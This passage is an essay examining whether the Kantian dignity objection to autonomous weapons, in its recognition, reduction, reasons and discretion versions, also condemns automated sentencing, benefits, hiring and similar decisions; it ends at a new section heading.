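# Does the Kantian objection to killing by algorithm extend to other automated decisions about persons?

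## What is the Kantian objection to being killed by a machine?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Defenders of the Kantian objection hold that when such a weapon selects and kills a person, it violates his dignity, even if a human soldier could lawfully have killed him at the same moment. Most of the debate about these weapons instead concerns possible mistakes, such as misidentifying a hunter as a fighter or failing to detect that a wounded man has stopped fighting. The objection is named after Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher who gave the idea of human dignity its most influential form.

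The objection also has a political history. In September 2009 the philosopher Peter Asaro and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose mission statement included the line "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, later defended that position on human rights grounds. In 2013 the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to suspend the development of autonomous weapons. States began yearly talks on these weapons in 2014. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) still calls for safeguards against automating life-and-death decisions in practice.

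Defenders of the objection can accept that some killing in war is permissible and ask only what wrong the machine's involvement adds. Because the objection concerns the machine's role, it may also apply to other automated decisions. Heyns points out in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* that computers already help to determine who gets credit, how much tax a person owes and whether he receives social benefits. A prisoner or a welfare claimant may have the same complaint as the soldier if the wrong lies in letting a machine decide something grave about a person, but perhaps not if it lies in the killing.

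### Persons and prices

Kant stated his supreme principle of morality in several forms in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). The relevant one here is the formula of humanity (4:429 in the standard volume and page numbering), which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, "never simply as a means, but always at the same time as an end". Ulgen (2017) uses this translation in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*.

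The word "simply" matters because people routinely use one another as means without doing anything wrong. A passenger uses a bus driver to get across town, but the driver has taken the job for purposes of her own. We treat someone as a *mere* means when we use him for our purposes without regard to his standing as someone who chooses his own ends.

"Humanity" is also a technical term, meaning rational agency. Ulgen describes this as the capacity to understand and reason, to make moral rules and live under them, and to reflect on what one is doing. People who have this capacity have humanity in this sense whether or not they use it well, including criminals and enemy soldiers fighting for a bad cause.

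A few pages later, at 4:434–435, Kant distinguishes dignity from price. Whatever has a price can be replaced by an equivalent. He says that skill and diligence at work have a market price, and that wit and a lively imagination have a "fancy price" because people enjoy them. Something has dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant finds dignity only in morality, and in humanity so far as it is capable of morality. Dignity in this sense is a worth that every person has and that nobody may trade against other goods.

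The Kantian principle limits how we may reason about killing. We may not treat a person as one quantity among others, to be sacrificed whenever the total improves. This does not rule out all killing, and Kant himself approved of the death penalty. But a defender of autonomous weapons who argues that they would save more lives than they take has not yet answered the Kantian objection, although any sane person will want to weigh that argument.

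"Dignity" also has an everyday sense, as in "a dignified death", and the two senses get mixed up. The military analyst Paul Scharre called the dignity argument "an unusual, almost bizarre critique", because no tradition of war gives soldiers a right to a dignified death. C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired American colonel who teaches military ethics, quotes this remark in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*. He replies that it misses the point, because the complaint is about what moral agents owe one another when they decide, and death by robot need not be more horrible than death by rifle for that complaint to apply.

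The American philosopher Stephen Darwall named what they owe in "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977). He distinguished appraisal respect, which is esteem for someone's merits, from recognition respect, which is giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, whatever his merits. A soldier can despise the man he is aiming at and still owe him recognition respect. On Darwall's account, a person shows recognition respect through what he allows to count when he deliberates about what to do.

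The objection to machines starts from that last point. If respect lies partly in the deliberating, the same result can be respectful or disrespectful depending on how it came about, and a result reached without any deliberation looks suspect. If respect depended only on whether people end up alive or dead, in prison or free, there would be nothing to object to in a machine that reached every result a respectful person would reach.

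### What makes it the machine's decision

Definitions of autonomous weapons differ on borderline cases. Asaro works from the United States Air Force's "kill chain", a cycle of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. He counts a system as an autonomous weapon if it carries out the "target" or "engage" step independently of direct human control. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, even if its flying is automatic, because a person still chooses the target and fires. Robert Sparrow, another of the committee's founders, added a condition to exclude landmines, which also kill without further orders. The weapon must be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about whom it will attack and why.

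Outside war, the general term is *automated decision*, meaning a decision about a particular person that a computer system produces, with or without human review. In legal language, a *solely automated decision* is one in which no human takes a meaningful part. "Meaningful" is needed because a person can take part without contributing anything. Asaro imagines a poorly trained operator who presses a button to approve each target on a list, and thinks such a person may be no better than an automaton. Approval of this kind, which adds no judgement to the machine's output, is *nominal review*.

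None of these definitions implies that a computer decides things in the way a person does. Whether it does is part of the dispute.

### The recognition version

Sparrow built his argument on Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972), an essay prompted by the Vietnam War that tries to explain why certain acts stay wrong even when their likely benefits outweigh the harm. Nagel observes that war, conflict and aggression are relations between persons, and concludes that hostile treatment of a person is appropriate only if something about that person makes it so. A gunner firing on a trench gives the people in it grounds to fire back at him, but not to bomb his children, even if that would end the battle sooner. Nagel adds that what we do to someone intentionally should be "aimed at him as a subject", and should express an attitude to him rather than merely to the situation he is part of.

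Nagel was thinking of napalm and area bombing. Sparrow, in 2016, carried the idea over to robots. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Violence against a person is permissible, even in war, only if whoever inflicts it relates to him as a person and attacks him because of something about him.
2. Only a being that can recognise persons can relate to anyone in this way.
3. An autonomous weapon cannot recognise persons, and when it selects a target, no one else selects him.
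4. So an autonomous weapon's attack on a person lacks the relation that would make it permissible.

As Pfaff explains in The Strategy Bridge, the relation depends on whether the attacker's reasons take account of the respect due to this particular human being. A sniper can meet that standard without contact and without the target knowing that anyone is aiming at him.

Sparrow himself saw that the third step is weak. We can just as well regard the robot as a tool and say that the officer who launches it does the killing. She does not know whom it will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away. When someone lays a mine, there is not even a fact yet about who the victim will be. If people who fire missiles and lay mines can stand in Nagel's relation to those they kill, so can the officer who launches the robot.

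Sparrow therefore appealed to convention. Armies treat the mutilation of corpses as a crime, although a corpse feels nothing, because mutilation expresses contempt for the dead person's humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on shared understandings. Sparrow argued that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses the same contempt, and that if this understanding is shared, sending the robot does express contempt.

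He conceded that this is much less than the original argument promised. It makes the wrong depend on how people feel about machines, which may change. Critics doubted even this weaker claim. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's article of the same title, argues that his contrast between autonomous weapons and the weapons armies already accept is illusory. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe more generally that critics of autonomous weapons have struggled to say why it should matter morally whether a soldier is killed by a machine or by another soldier. Sparrow continues the argument in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, extending it from single weapons to whole autonomous operations.

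### The reduction version

Heyns puts the emphasis on the person at the receiving end. His phrase for the new situation is "death by algorithm". The calculation, he writes, literally reduces its targets to the noughts and ones of digital code, and makes one person's death indistinguishable from that of anybody else who happens to come within range. He compares this with slavery and rape, in which people treat others as objects with a merely instrumental value, and with massacres, in which the victims have no value at all. The argument comes to this:

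1. Every person has a worth that no one may reduce to usefulness or exchange for something else, so others must deal with him as a separate and irreplaceable individual.
2. An autonomous weapon deals with a person only as data that fit or fail to fit a target description.
3. To deal with a person only as data is to treat him as an object.
4. So death by algorithm violates a person's dignity, even where the law of war permits killing him.

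The objection depends heavily on the word "only". A doctor who reads a blood count is looking at data about her patient, but nobody accuses her of reducing him to an object, because she uses the numbers to serve a concern she already has for him. An artillery officer working from a grid reference has much less of that concern, and may never think about individuals at all. If the officer's shelling is permissible, handling people as data is not enough to make a killing wrong. Heyns must also claim that with an autonomous weapon, nobody in the whole process has more than the data.

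Heyns argues that when the attacker is human, a killing has to be lawful and a human being has to think it warranted in the particular case. An autonomous weapon removes the second requirement. His example is Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a crippled American bomber in December 1943 and escorted it to safety, though shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. Heyns admits that few targets in modern war have any real chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity, but he says that until now the hope of doing so has never been completely ruled out.

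Part of Heyns's case is that whoever programs or activates the weapon decides in advance, in the abstract, that people who meet certain criteria will die. He likens this to the mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature fixes the sentence for everyone in a category and leaves the judge no room to consider the individual. He also cites the German Constitutional Court, which in 2006 struck down a law allowing the defence minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down. Humans were the decision-makers in both comparisons, so if Heyns is right about these cases, people can commit the wrong of reduction without any computer, by writing a sufficiently rigid rule.

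### The reasons version

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, thought that most philosophical arguments against autonomous weapons lacked substance, and offered two of their own. One is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules for a computer to follow. This is a claim about what machines can do, so it would not apply to a machine that judged well by some other method. Their other argument is meant to hold even if the machine's judgement is perfect.

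It turns on an imaginary soldier, a sociopath. He attacks only legitimate targets and he follows the laws of war, but the fact that an act would kill someone carries no weight with him. Purves and his co-authors expect us to be uneasy about sending him into battle, and they set beside him a soldier who kills lawful targets out of racism. Neither man does anything that a decent soldier would not have done. What is missing, or corrupt, is why they do it. Just war theory has long had a place for this thought, in the requirement that those who fight should have a right intention. Applied to machines:

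1. Whoever decides to kill a person ought to act for the right reasons, meaning the considerations that make the killing permissible.
2. To act for a reason, one must take some consideration to count in favour of acting.
3. An autonomous weapon does not take anything to count in favour of anything.
4. So there is always a moral reason against leaving the decision to kill to an autonomous weapon.

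Purves and colleagues conclude only that there is a pro tanto objection to autonomous weapons, one that always counts against using them but that other considerations can outweigh. They would accept that using such weapons might be right on balance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept the odd consequence that the objection applies to a clever landmine, one that can distinguish soldiers from children, but not to a stupid one, since only the clever mine selects whom to kill. They reply that the clever mine could still be the better weapon all things considered.

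Our unease about the sociopath may be plain distrust, which would limit what the example can prove. People expect a man without conscience to do something terrible eventually, and it is hard for them to drop that expectation just because a philosopher has stipulated that he won't. The racist is the better example, because many people think worse of his act even after the fact, when they know that his victim was a lawful target. But the racist has bad reasons and the machine is supposed to have none, so the objection needs a further argument to show that having no reasons is objectionable in the same way.

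The third premise is also harder to defend now. Purves and his co-authors had in mind narrow systems that could not hold a conversation, and one could dismiss the idea that such systems weigh considerations. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a robot able to tell friend from foe will sometimes err, and that a useful one would therefore have to interpret human blame and respond to it. A machine that did this, or that could fluently explain the case for and against a strike, would at least behave as though it weighed considerations. To keep the premise, one now has to hold that this behavior is not enough, and that taking something as a reason requires an attitude, perhaps a conscious one, that machines lack. That may be true, but it is a thesis in the philosophy of mind, and one can no longer infer it from the machine's limitations.

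### The discretion version

Asaro starts from law. He argues that the rules of war on whom soldiers may attack need someone to interpret them, unlike the rules of chess, which a computer can simply execute. For example, according to guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a civilian who helps one side loses his protection only while he takes a direct part in hostilities. That depends on three tests: how much harm his act is likely to do, whether it causes the harm directly, and whether he means it to help one party against another. Applying these tests requires an understanding of tactics, causes and intentions in a particular situation.

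From there he moves to the courtroom. Due process, as he understands it, entitles a person to challenge the rules themselves, to ask whether they fit his case, and to appeal to human understanding. The steps are these:

1. No rule that people write in advance settles every case that falls under its words.
2. When a decision would override someone's basic rights, he has a claim that somebody consider whether the rule ought to apply to him.
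3. An automated process applies its rule and cannot consider that question.
4. So no automated process may make such a decision, however well it performs.

"However well it performs" is Asaro's own view. He allows computers to advise, and says that a machine that distinguished civilians from combatants better than any human should help soldiers do so, but never replace them. He defends the third premise in two independent ways. Sometimes he says that no known system can balance conflicting interpretations as a court does, which is a claim about technology in 2012. At other times he says that human judgement is part of what justice *is*, so even a flawless automatic decision would not count as a verdict. Only the second defence would still apply to better machines, and it is harder to establish.

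Due process is an awkward model for the battlefield. An infantryman in an enemy's sights gets no hearing, whether the enemy is a robot or a human soldier. Nobody tells him the rule or invites him to contest it, though a human soldier may think for a moment about whether to fire. A defendant does have a right to challenge the rule, as does a person appealing against the loss of her benefits. Of the four versions of the objection, the due process version is the one that fits civilian decisions more naturally than the killing it was meant to condemn.

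### Supposing the machine never errs

Each version of the objection is supposed to hold even for a perfect weapon, one that fires the same missile at the same lawful target, at the same second, as a conscientious soldier would have. Such a weapon doesn't raise the more familiar worries about accuracy or bias, at least if bias means mistakes that fall more heavily on one group than on another. It also never kills the wrong person, so it avoids the accountability worry that no one may be answerable for such a death.

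Heyns draws the same distinction with two questions, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?", and in discussing the second he assumes that the weapon hits a legitimate target. For him, part of the worry about accountability remains even then, because he thinks even a lawful killing ought to weigh on somebody's conscience, and in a war fought by machines it may weigh on nobody's.

The supposition of a perfect weapon is artificial, and some will say that it undermines the objection, because sparing innocent people is itself a way of respecting them. Pfaff makes a similar argument in The Strategy Bridge. He grants that it seems wrong to hand legal judgments to a machine even when the judgment is correct, but he opposes a ban on autonomous weapons. He borrows the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum's principle that if a policy sometimes benefits a person and never disadvantages him, those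 who follow it can claim to be acting for his sake. Pfaff reasons that more precise weapons would put no one at greater risk, so using them can be a form of respect.

That argument is strong for civilians but much weaker for the soldier the weapon is targeting. He hardly benefits from a machine that finds its targets more reliably, and the Kantian objection is about his dignity.

The versions also differ in force. Asaro's is a flat prohibition, and Heyns likens his to the ban on torture, which holds even when torture would save lives. Sparrow thinks his argument is strong enough to support a treaty. Only the reasons version explicitly allows for other considerations to outweigh it. So even if the objection extends to courts and offices, it might either rule out automated decisions there or be one consideration among several.

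### Four correct decisions

The same supposition allows a fair comparison of the following cases. In each, the decision is solely automated and the outcome is the one a careful, well-informed human would have reached.

An autonomous weapon identifies and kills an enemy soldier who is armed, in uniform, and far from any civilian, and who has shown no sign of surrendering.

A court has convicted a defendant of burglary after a fair trial. A computer system sets her sentence at two years in prison, and a thoughtful judge who read her file would have given her the same sentence.

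A claimant applies for a housing benefit whose conditions he does not meet. The system refuses him.

A private company rejects a job applicant before anyone has opened her file. Several candidates were better qualified, and a fair recruiter would have rejected her too.

A decision is "correct" here only if the system followed its rule, the rule is sound, and nothing about the case calls for an exception. If the claimant's circumstances clearly called for an exception and the computer missed it, he has suffered an ordinary error, and one can object to that without appealing to Kant. The decisions in all four cases are correct in this sense, so any remaining complaint is about having a machine decide.

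Some of the objection's defenders already treat killing in war and civilian decisions as though the same principle governed both. Asaro says that similar arguments might cover automated detention, deportation, eviction and the denial of healthcare. Heyns holds that justice is "ultimately a strictly human affair" and would not accept a computer as a judge even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a human's. He treats self-driving cars differently because their makers design them to avoid harm. Pfaff argues from the civilian case to the military one, saying that if it seems wrong to let a machine impose a legal penalty, it must be worse to let one take a life.

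Whether the objection extends to other automated decisions depends on which of its premises are about death and which are only about a decision concerning a person. Some might be just as plausible with "refuse" or "reject" in place of "kill", while others might no longer be convincing if nobody dies.

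## Does the objection condemn too much?

Philosophers often test a principle by applying it to cases it was not designed for. If a principle against autonomous weapons also condemns a practice that almost everybody accepts, then either the principle is false or people have accepted the practice too readily. The Kantian objection is especially open to this test because most of its premises are about machines rather than death.

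### The premises without the killing

Sparrow's recognition version starts from the claim that violence against a person is permissible only if the attacker relates to him as a person. Replacing "violence against" with "a decision about" gives the claim that nobody may decide about a person without relating to him as one. Nagel's principle was already nearly that broad. The sentence Sparrow quotes from him in *Robots and Respect* covers "whatever one does to another person intentionally", which includes refusing a loan as well as bombing. The steps about machines still apply, since a system that cannot recognise a soldier as a person cannot recognise a borrower as one. But the broader opening claim is harder to believe. A cash machine that refuses a customer because her account is empty does not relate to her as a person, and that gives her no grounds for complaint.

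The reduction version of the objection applies to other automated decisions almost unchanged, because death enters only in its conclusion. Heyns is willing to extend the objection beyond killing. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, quotes his proposal that "meaningful human control", the diplomats' term for a person's real influence over what a weapon does, should guide the use of artificial intelligence in general. The wider argument loses the support that Heyns drew from slavery and massacre, because being refused a housing benefit has little in common with either.

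The reasons version is explicitly restricted. Purves and colleagues require people to act for the right reasons "in deciding matters of life and death", as Dombrovszki (2021) points out in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Yet one of their examples to show that reasons matter does not involve death. Someone who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up acts generously, while someone who gives her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous acts spitefully. If reasons can change the moral character of giving flowers, they can presumably also change that of sentencing someone to prison.

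Asaro's discretion version is also limited, but to decisions about basic rights rather than death. That clearly includes a prison sentence but probably not a rejected job application, because nobody has a right to a particular job.

Pfaff writes in The Strategy Bridge that if it is wrong to treat persons as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. In full, the general objection is that machines should not make decisions about persons, because such decisions must come from someone who can recognise them as persons and act for reasons, and no machine can do this.

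### Driverless cars

Purves and his co-authors anticipated that if the reasons version of the objection condemns autonomous weapons, it also seems to condemn driverless cars. A driverless car that cannot stop in time may have to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting another, and it does not choose for the right reasons, or for any reasons. Yet most people who recoil from autonomous weapons feel no such aversion to driverless cars, and many look forward to them.

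Defenders of the Kantian objection offered two replies to the charge that it also condemns driverless cars. The first is that driverless cars have a peaceful purpose, making traffic safer, and that lethal choices are not part of their normal operation. The second is that these cars rarely make such choices, whereas an autonomous weapon makes them continually.

Dombrovszki thinks the point about rarity fails. Soldiers are legitimate targets in war, he argues, so we should compare only the civilians whom each machine kills by accident, and there the difference is slight. He also asks how many lethal decisions a machine may make before it becomes objectionable. That question is fair, but the comparison wrongly excludes the soldiers whom the weapon kills lawfully. The Kantian objection concerns them, and excluding them assumes that they have no complaint. Whether rarity helps depends on how strong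 the objection is. If a lethal decision by a machine is a wrong that other considerations can outweigh, the objection to a car that hardly ever makes one is weak. If such decisions are forbidden outright, their rarity does not make them permissible.

Dombrovszki is more interested in the point about purpose, which he suspects explains most of the hostility to these weapons, since people dislike things whose function is to kill. He answers that in a just war the weapon's purpose is to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner. But a car's designers want it to hit nobody, while a weapon does its job by hitting the man it has selected, so somebody intended the harm to him even if good follows from it.

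Neither reply exempts the civilian systems, because the burdens they impose are neither accidental nor rare. A sentencing system exists to impose burdens on the particular people whose files it receives, and a benefits system refuses claimants every working day. The considerations that exempt the driverless car therefore leave the burglar and the claimant in the same position as the soldier, unless restricting the objection to matters of life and death is enough by itself to distinguish them.

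Purves and colleagues did not insist on their replies. They thought an objection would be better if it did not apply to civilian technology, but they did not require this, and they allowed that any sound objection to the weapons might apply to that technology too. They wanted a high bar for every machine that makes morally serious decisions. In a passage that Dombrovszki quotes, they add, "It is plausible that no autonomous system could meet this bar".

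Dombrovszki has two further complaints about the argument made by Purves and colleagues. The first is that commanders carry the responsibility in an army, so perhaps only they need the right intention. Purves and colleagues had anticipated this, and replied that we care about a police officer's intentions even when he is doing his official duty. The second is that armies want machines without a moral sense because such machines follow orders exactly, so the likeness to a sociopathic soldier is "not a bug, but a feature". This explains why an army might buy such machines, but nobody had disputed that.

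His main charge is that critics apply a double standard. They doubt that a weapon could tell a fighter from a civilian, yet they expect a car in a busy city to read a policeman's hand signals, cope with drivers who bend the rules, and perhaps judge when to exceed the speed limit slightly. Philosophers look for a fair way to assign responsibility when a car kills someone by mistake, but they propose a ban when a weapon does so. He concludes that we should either welcome all these potentially lethal technologies or rule them all out. Most of his examples concern mistakes, so they do not answer an objection that applies even to a weapon that makes none. And even if critics do apply a double standard, they could correct it by worrying more about cars rather than less about weapons.

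### Missiles, mines and robots

Long-range weapons are a harder comparison, because armies do aim them at people. Sparrow had conceded that firing a missile at distant coordinates resembles launching a robot, and Jenkins and Purves, in a reply also titled *Robots and Respect*, denied any moral difference between the two. They added that if sending soldiers would be permissible, and robots would kill fewer civilians, then sending the robots is consistent with respect.

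In the original *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow had observed that the comparison might make people less comfortable with missiles and mines, and many are already uneasy about mines. He also noticed that advocates praise autonomous weapons for making complex decisions without an operator, yet call them tools when someone asks who did the killing. The more a machine decides, the harder it is to believe that it transmits the officer's intention to the victim. Still, he accepted that at least some of the systems then planned would have no agency and would only transmit their users' intentions.

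Defenders of autonomous weapons also argue that a Hellfire missile kills its victim in the same way whether it comes from a helicopter with a crew, a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous aircraft. Sparrow answers that if the autonomous aircraft is only the officer's tool, the whole aircraft is her weapon, and her choice of that weapon can express contempt even though the missile is the same. A claimant could say something similar about a letter of refusal, since he may mind whether a clerk or a computer produced it even if the wording is identical.

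In a rejoinder that Skerker and colleagues summarise, Sparrow complained that his critics considered only the civilians the robots would spare. He argued that some weapons are evil in themselves because they fail to acknowledge the humanity of their targets. Skerker and colleagues reply that the weapons usually put in this class, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, which autonomous weapons need not do. But if mutilating a corpse is also wrong, suffering can't be the whole explanation, and the reply doesn't rule out Sparrow's category. His case for putting autonomous weapons in it still rests on convention, however.

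Sharkey, a computer scientist who supports a ban, asked whether autonomous weapons offend against dignity in a way that other weapons do not. One can hold that all war offends against dignity, that every weapon causing extreme suffering does, or that death by algorithm is special because the machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes. She concluded that autonomous weapons do offend against human dignity but are not unique in this. Other uses of robots can too, such as leaving old people entirely in the care of machines. She therefore advised campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

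Her finding depends a good deal on what dignity means. Birnbacher, one of the writers she discusses, understands it as a short list of basic rights, including a minimum quality of life and freedom from severe humiliation. On his account, autonomous weapons threaten dignity mainly through the dread they cause among civilians, which remotely piloted drones can also cause. That is plausible, but it has little to do with who or what decides. A claimant who receives a correct and politely worded refusal feels no such dread, and on Birnbacher's account he has no complaint unless the refusal leaves him in severe need. Understanding dignity this way makes it easy to show that the weapons are not unique, but only because it drops the objection to the machine's part in the decision.

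Skerker and colleagues try to distinguish the missile from the robot in another way. They treat soldiers on both sides as parties to an unspoken contract. By enlisting, a soldier gives up his claim not to be attacked, but only to enemy soldiers who follow the rules and have given up the same claim in return. They argue that nobody can give up such a claim to something that cannot bear duties, and that those who receive permission to attack may not pass it on. Similarly, a client who lets her accountant see her financial papers has not agreed to let him send them to another firm. An officer who fires a missile uses his permission himself, and he can grasp the gravity of what he is doing even from a great distance. An officer who launches a robot hands the choice of target to a machine that enemy soldiers have not permitted to attack them.

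The theory behind this argument extends beyond soldiers, though the argument itself seems to confine the objection to them. Skerker and colleagues derive the contract from a general duty to support just institutions, which they illustrate with the police. Citizens give up certain claims, such as the claim not to be detained, to officers who follow the rules, so that the officers can protect everyone. If people can make such concessions only to beings that bear duties, they have conceded nothing to a machine that orders an arrest or sets a prison sentence. A private employer is different, because an applicant has no claim to the job and the employer needs no concession from her to refuse it. The benefits office is harder to place, since it withholds help and does not use force. This reasoning depends on a contract that nobody signed, and Skerker and colleagues offer it more to explain why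 people find the weapons grotesque than to persuade anyone who doubts that the contract exists.

### Officials who apply a fixed rule

Much of public life consists of people applying rules without leeway. An official refuses a pension because the applicant is a month too young. Examiners mark scripts by candidate number so that they cannot know whose work they are reading, and most candidates regard this as a protection. Both treat the individual as little more than an entry that does or doesn't fit a description. If that is enough to treat someone as an object, the reduction version of the objection implies that the examiners act wrongly. This is surely mistaken, because impartiality often requires us to ignore most of what makes a person particular.

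The recognition and reasons versions make the pension official easier to excuse. She is a person, and she could recognise the applicant as one even if she doesn't bother to. Skerker and colleagues defend a view of this kind, on which the capacity to act for moral reasons matters whether or not it is exercised. They adopted it because they saw that the original argument about reasons would favour machines if most soldiers killed out of hatred, since a machine has neither right reasons nor wrong ones.

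The emphasis on capacity avoids that result but creates another problem. Imagine a recruiter who rejects an underqualified candidate out of contempt for her race. A fair recruiter would also have rejected her, but this one had the capacity to act well and didn't use it. It is hard to believe that he treated her better than a program with no attitude towards her would have.

The philosopher Michael Robillard has a different reply. He argues that an autonomous weapon makes no genuine decisions. It carries out conditional orders that its designers gave in advance, so its human designers made the decisions. Skerker and colleagues object that soldiers have a moral relationship with the people who use weapons against them, not with the people who design those weapons. Otherwise, an elderly engineer might be a legitimate target because of an aircraft he worked on thirty years earlier. That is a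 good reason not to treat engineers as combatants, but it does not show that they made no decisions about how the weapon would act.

Robillard's reply works best where somebody wrote the rule. A legislature that sets an income limit for housing benefit has decided what happens to everyone above the limit, and a computer that compares a claimant's income with that limit only applies the decision. The reply is much weaker for systems that learn from examples. A company that trains a model on its past hiring has chosen a method, and perhaps nobody there can say what rule the model learned. Even in the housing benefit case, nobody decided about the particular claimant, because the legislature decided only about a category of people. This is what Heyns dislikes about rigid rules, whether or not a computer applies them.

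### Machines that give reasons and answer appeals

Every version of the objection includes a premise about what machines cannot do, and the philosophers who wrote these premises were thinking of much weaker machines than today's. Sparrow argued in *Robots and Respect* that a machine could tell murder from other killing only if it could reliably apply concepts such as intention, rights and justice. He expected computers to remain unable to do this for the foreseeable future. Jenkins and Purves replied in a note to their own *Robots and Respect* that recent progress had made worries about "understanding" moot. They cited AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Watson, which won a television quiz, as proof that machines could outperform people whether or not they understood what they were doing. These examples don't suit a dispute about ethics, since neither program could have explained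 why killing a prisoner is murder.

The leading AI systems of 2026 can explain a decision. They can also read a claimant's letter of appeal, identify a circumstance that whoever wrote the rule did not foresee, say why it matters, and revise the decision. This most weakens the discretion version, which depends on the premise that an automated process cannot consider whether its rule ought to apply. These systems do consider that, in every sense that an observer could check. The reduction version is weaker too, because a system that responds to the particular things the claimant wrote is doing more than matching him against a description. The system receives the letter as data, but this does not make it relevantly different from a clerk, who receives the letter as marks on paper.

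The reasons a system states may not be what produced its decision, although that is true of people too. Many automated decisions also still come from a score and a threshold, whatever the best systems could do. One can still object to those decisions, but the objection is then to crude systems and would not apply to better ones.

The premises that machines cannot recognise persons and cannot act for reasons are harder to rebut, because their defenders can still argue that recognising persons and acting for reasons require an inner life. The dispute is then about whether that is true.

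### Is good behaviour enough?

Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, holds that an autonomous weapon's behaviour is enough for at least what he calls basic respect, regardless of what the weapon understands. The weapon meets his standard if it acts as a responsible combatant would. Its attack must be militarily necessary, and it must distinguish combatants from civilians, not target civilians, and keep incidental harm to them as low as possible.

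Kahn argues from imagined cases. In one, an officer in a just war needs to capture a position, and the only soldiers available are likely to attack civilians. The officer also has autonomous weapons that distinguish civilians from combatants very accurately. Kahn thinks the officer may send the weapons, and must send them if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on civilians' dignity. He reaches the same verdict when a disciplined company of soldiers is available, provided the weapons are more accurate still and nothing else counts against them. His cases concern future weapons, since he wrote in 2022 that few if any existing ones could match well-trained soldiers at distinguishing civilians from combatants.

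Kahn does not deny that killing by machine may express contempt. Few people would object if a university sent a robot to clear disease-carrying vermin from a derelict building, and he grants that many would balk at dealing with human beings in the same way. But he ranks offences against dignity. Torture and enslavement violate basic dignity because they damage a person's ability to direct his own life, and preventing such violations comes first. Kahn thinks that passing up a chance to protect civilians is probably an offence of this kind. Contempt for enemy soldiers is more likely a lesser offence, since the attitude alone takes nothing away from them.

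This is a persuasive argument about what the officer should do, but it is less fair to the soldier. Kahn measures an offence by its effect on someone's life. The Kantian objection started from the idea that respect lies partly in how people decide, whatever the effects, and anyone who holds that idea will reject his measure.

Skerker and colleagues hold that even perfect imitation would not be enough. They argue that to appreciate the value of another person's life, one must first value one's own, which means knowing that one will die and having projects one cares about. A machine cannot fear death or savour life. In this respect it lacks something that even a sociopath has, since a sociopath cares about himself. On this view, a human and a machine that make the same calculation about civilian deaths and launch the same attack have not performed the same action.

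They also explain how a machine could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do while understanding nothing. Soldiers often go wrong because they mistake a camera for a gun or react too slowly when tired. A machine that avoided those mistakes might have a better record without any moral judgement. This explanation was good for the weapons they had in mind, but it is less convincing for a system that can discuss whether an attack would be justified, because the skill such a system displays is moral reasoning itself. The claim about mortality and projects is unaffected, because it was not about performance.

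Under Kahn's standard, the objection would fail entirely for civilian decisions. All four correct decisions would meet the standard, because in each the machine did what a careful human being would have done. Anyone who wants to keep the objection has to side with Skerker and colleagues, whose requirement is not specific to killing. An official hardly needs to fear death to refuse a housing benefit properly, but she may well need projects of her own to understand what it means to lose a home or two years of one's life. If a machine lacks such projects on the battlefield, it also lacks them in the office. So as machines behave better, the objection increasingly depends on a premise that applies to all of them.

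### Narrowing the objection

Some defenders may accept the wide conclusion. Heyns and Asaro come close, and Sharkey also thinks that the limitations of machines are a reason to restrict robots wherever they would significantly affect people. Moral criticism has overturned settled practice before. Sparrow points out that people once widely regarded chemical weapons as a legitimate means of war. But anyone who accepts the conclusion in full must also object to cash machines, and it is easier to doubt the principle than to believe that there is anything wrong with them.

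Purves and colleagues take the milder view that the objection is pro tanto, meaning that it can be outweighed, so the lives a driverless car saves can justify the car. This helps only if the objection's weight varies. If it weighed the same against a cash machine as against a missile strike, it would have to be either trivial or grave in both cases. The natural solution is to give it more weight the more a person stands to lose, so that it is heavy for a prison sentence and negligible for a parking permit. But the objection would then no longer support the flat ban campaigners want, and for decisions of middling importance, savings in time and money might outweigh it so regularly that it never made a difference.

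Others would give up the objection. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, claims that the argument from right reasons is unsound even against weapons. Worries about error and accountability would remain, and they may be enough for many practical purposes. But without the objection, only distrust could explain why people would mind having a sociopath as a judge even if all his sentences were correct.

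Limiting the scope of the objection is more promising. The comparison with cars suggests that it should cover only decisions in which somebody intends a burden to fall on the person. The cash machine example suggests that the decision must also require moral judgement. A machine needs no such judgement to refuse a withdrawal from an empty account, but a criminal sentence depends on how far the offender was to blame and how much that should count. On the objector's view, an algorithm cannot care whether it gets such a decision right, so it is reasonable to think that people owe the person affected something better than handing the decision to one.

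These limits exempt the driverless car and the cash machine from the objection without relying on the fact that the weapon kills. But they do not distinguish the weapon from the sentencing system, which also imposes an intended burden and performs a task that requires judgment. To condemn only the weapon, a defender of the objection would have to point to something about killing itself, such as its irreversibility.

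## Could the fact of killing make the case special?

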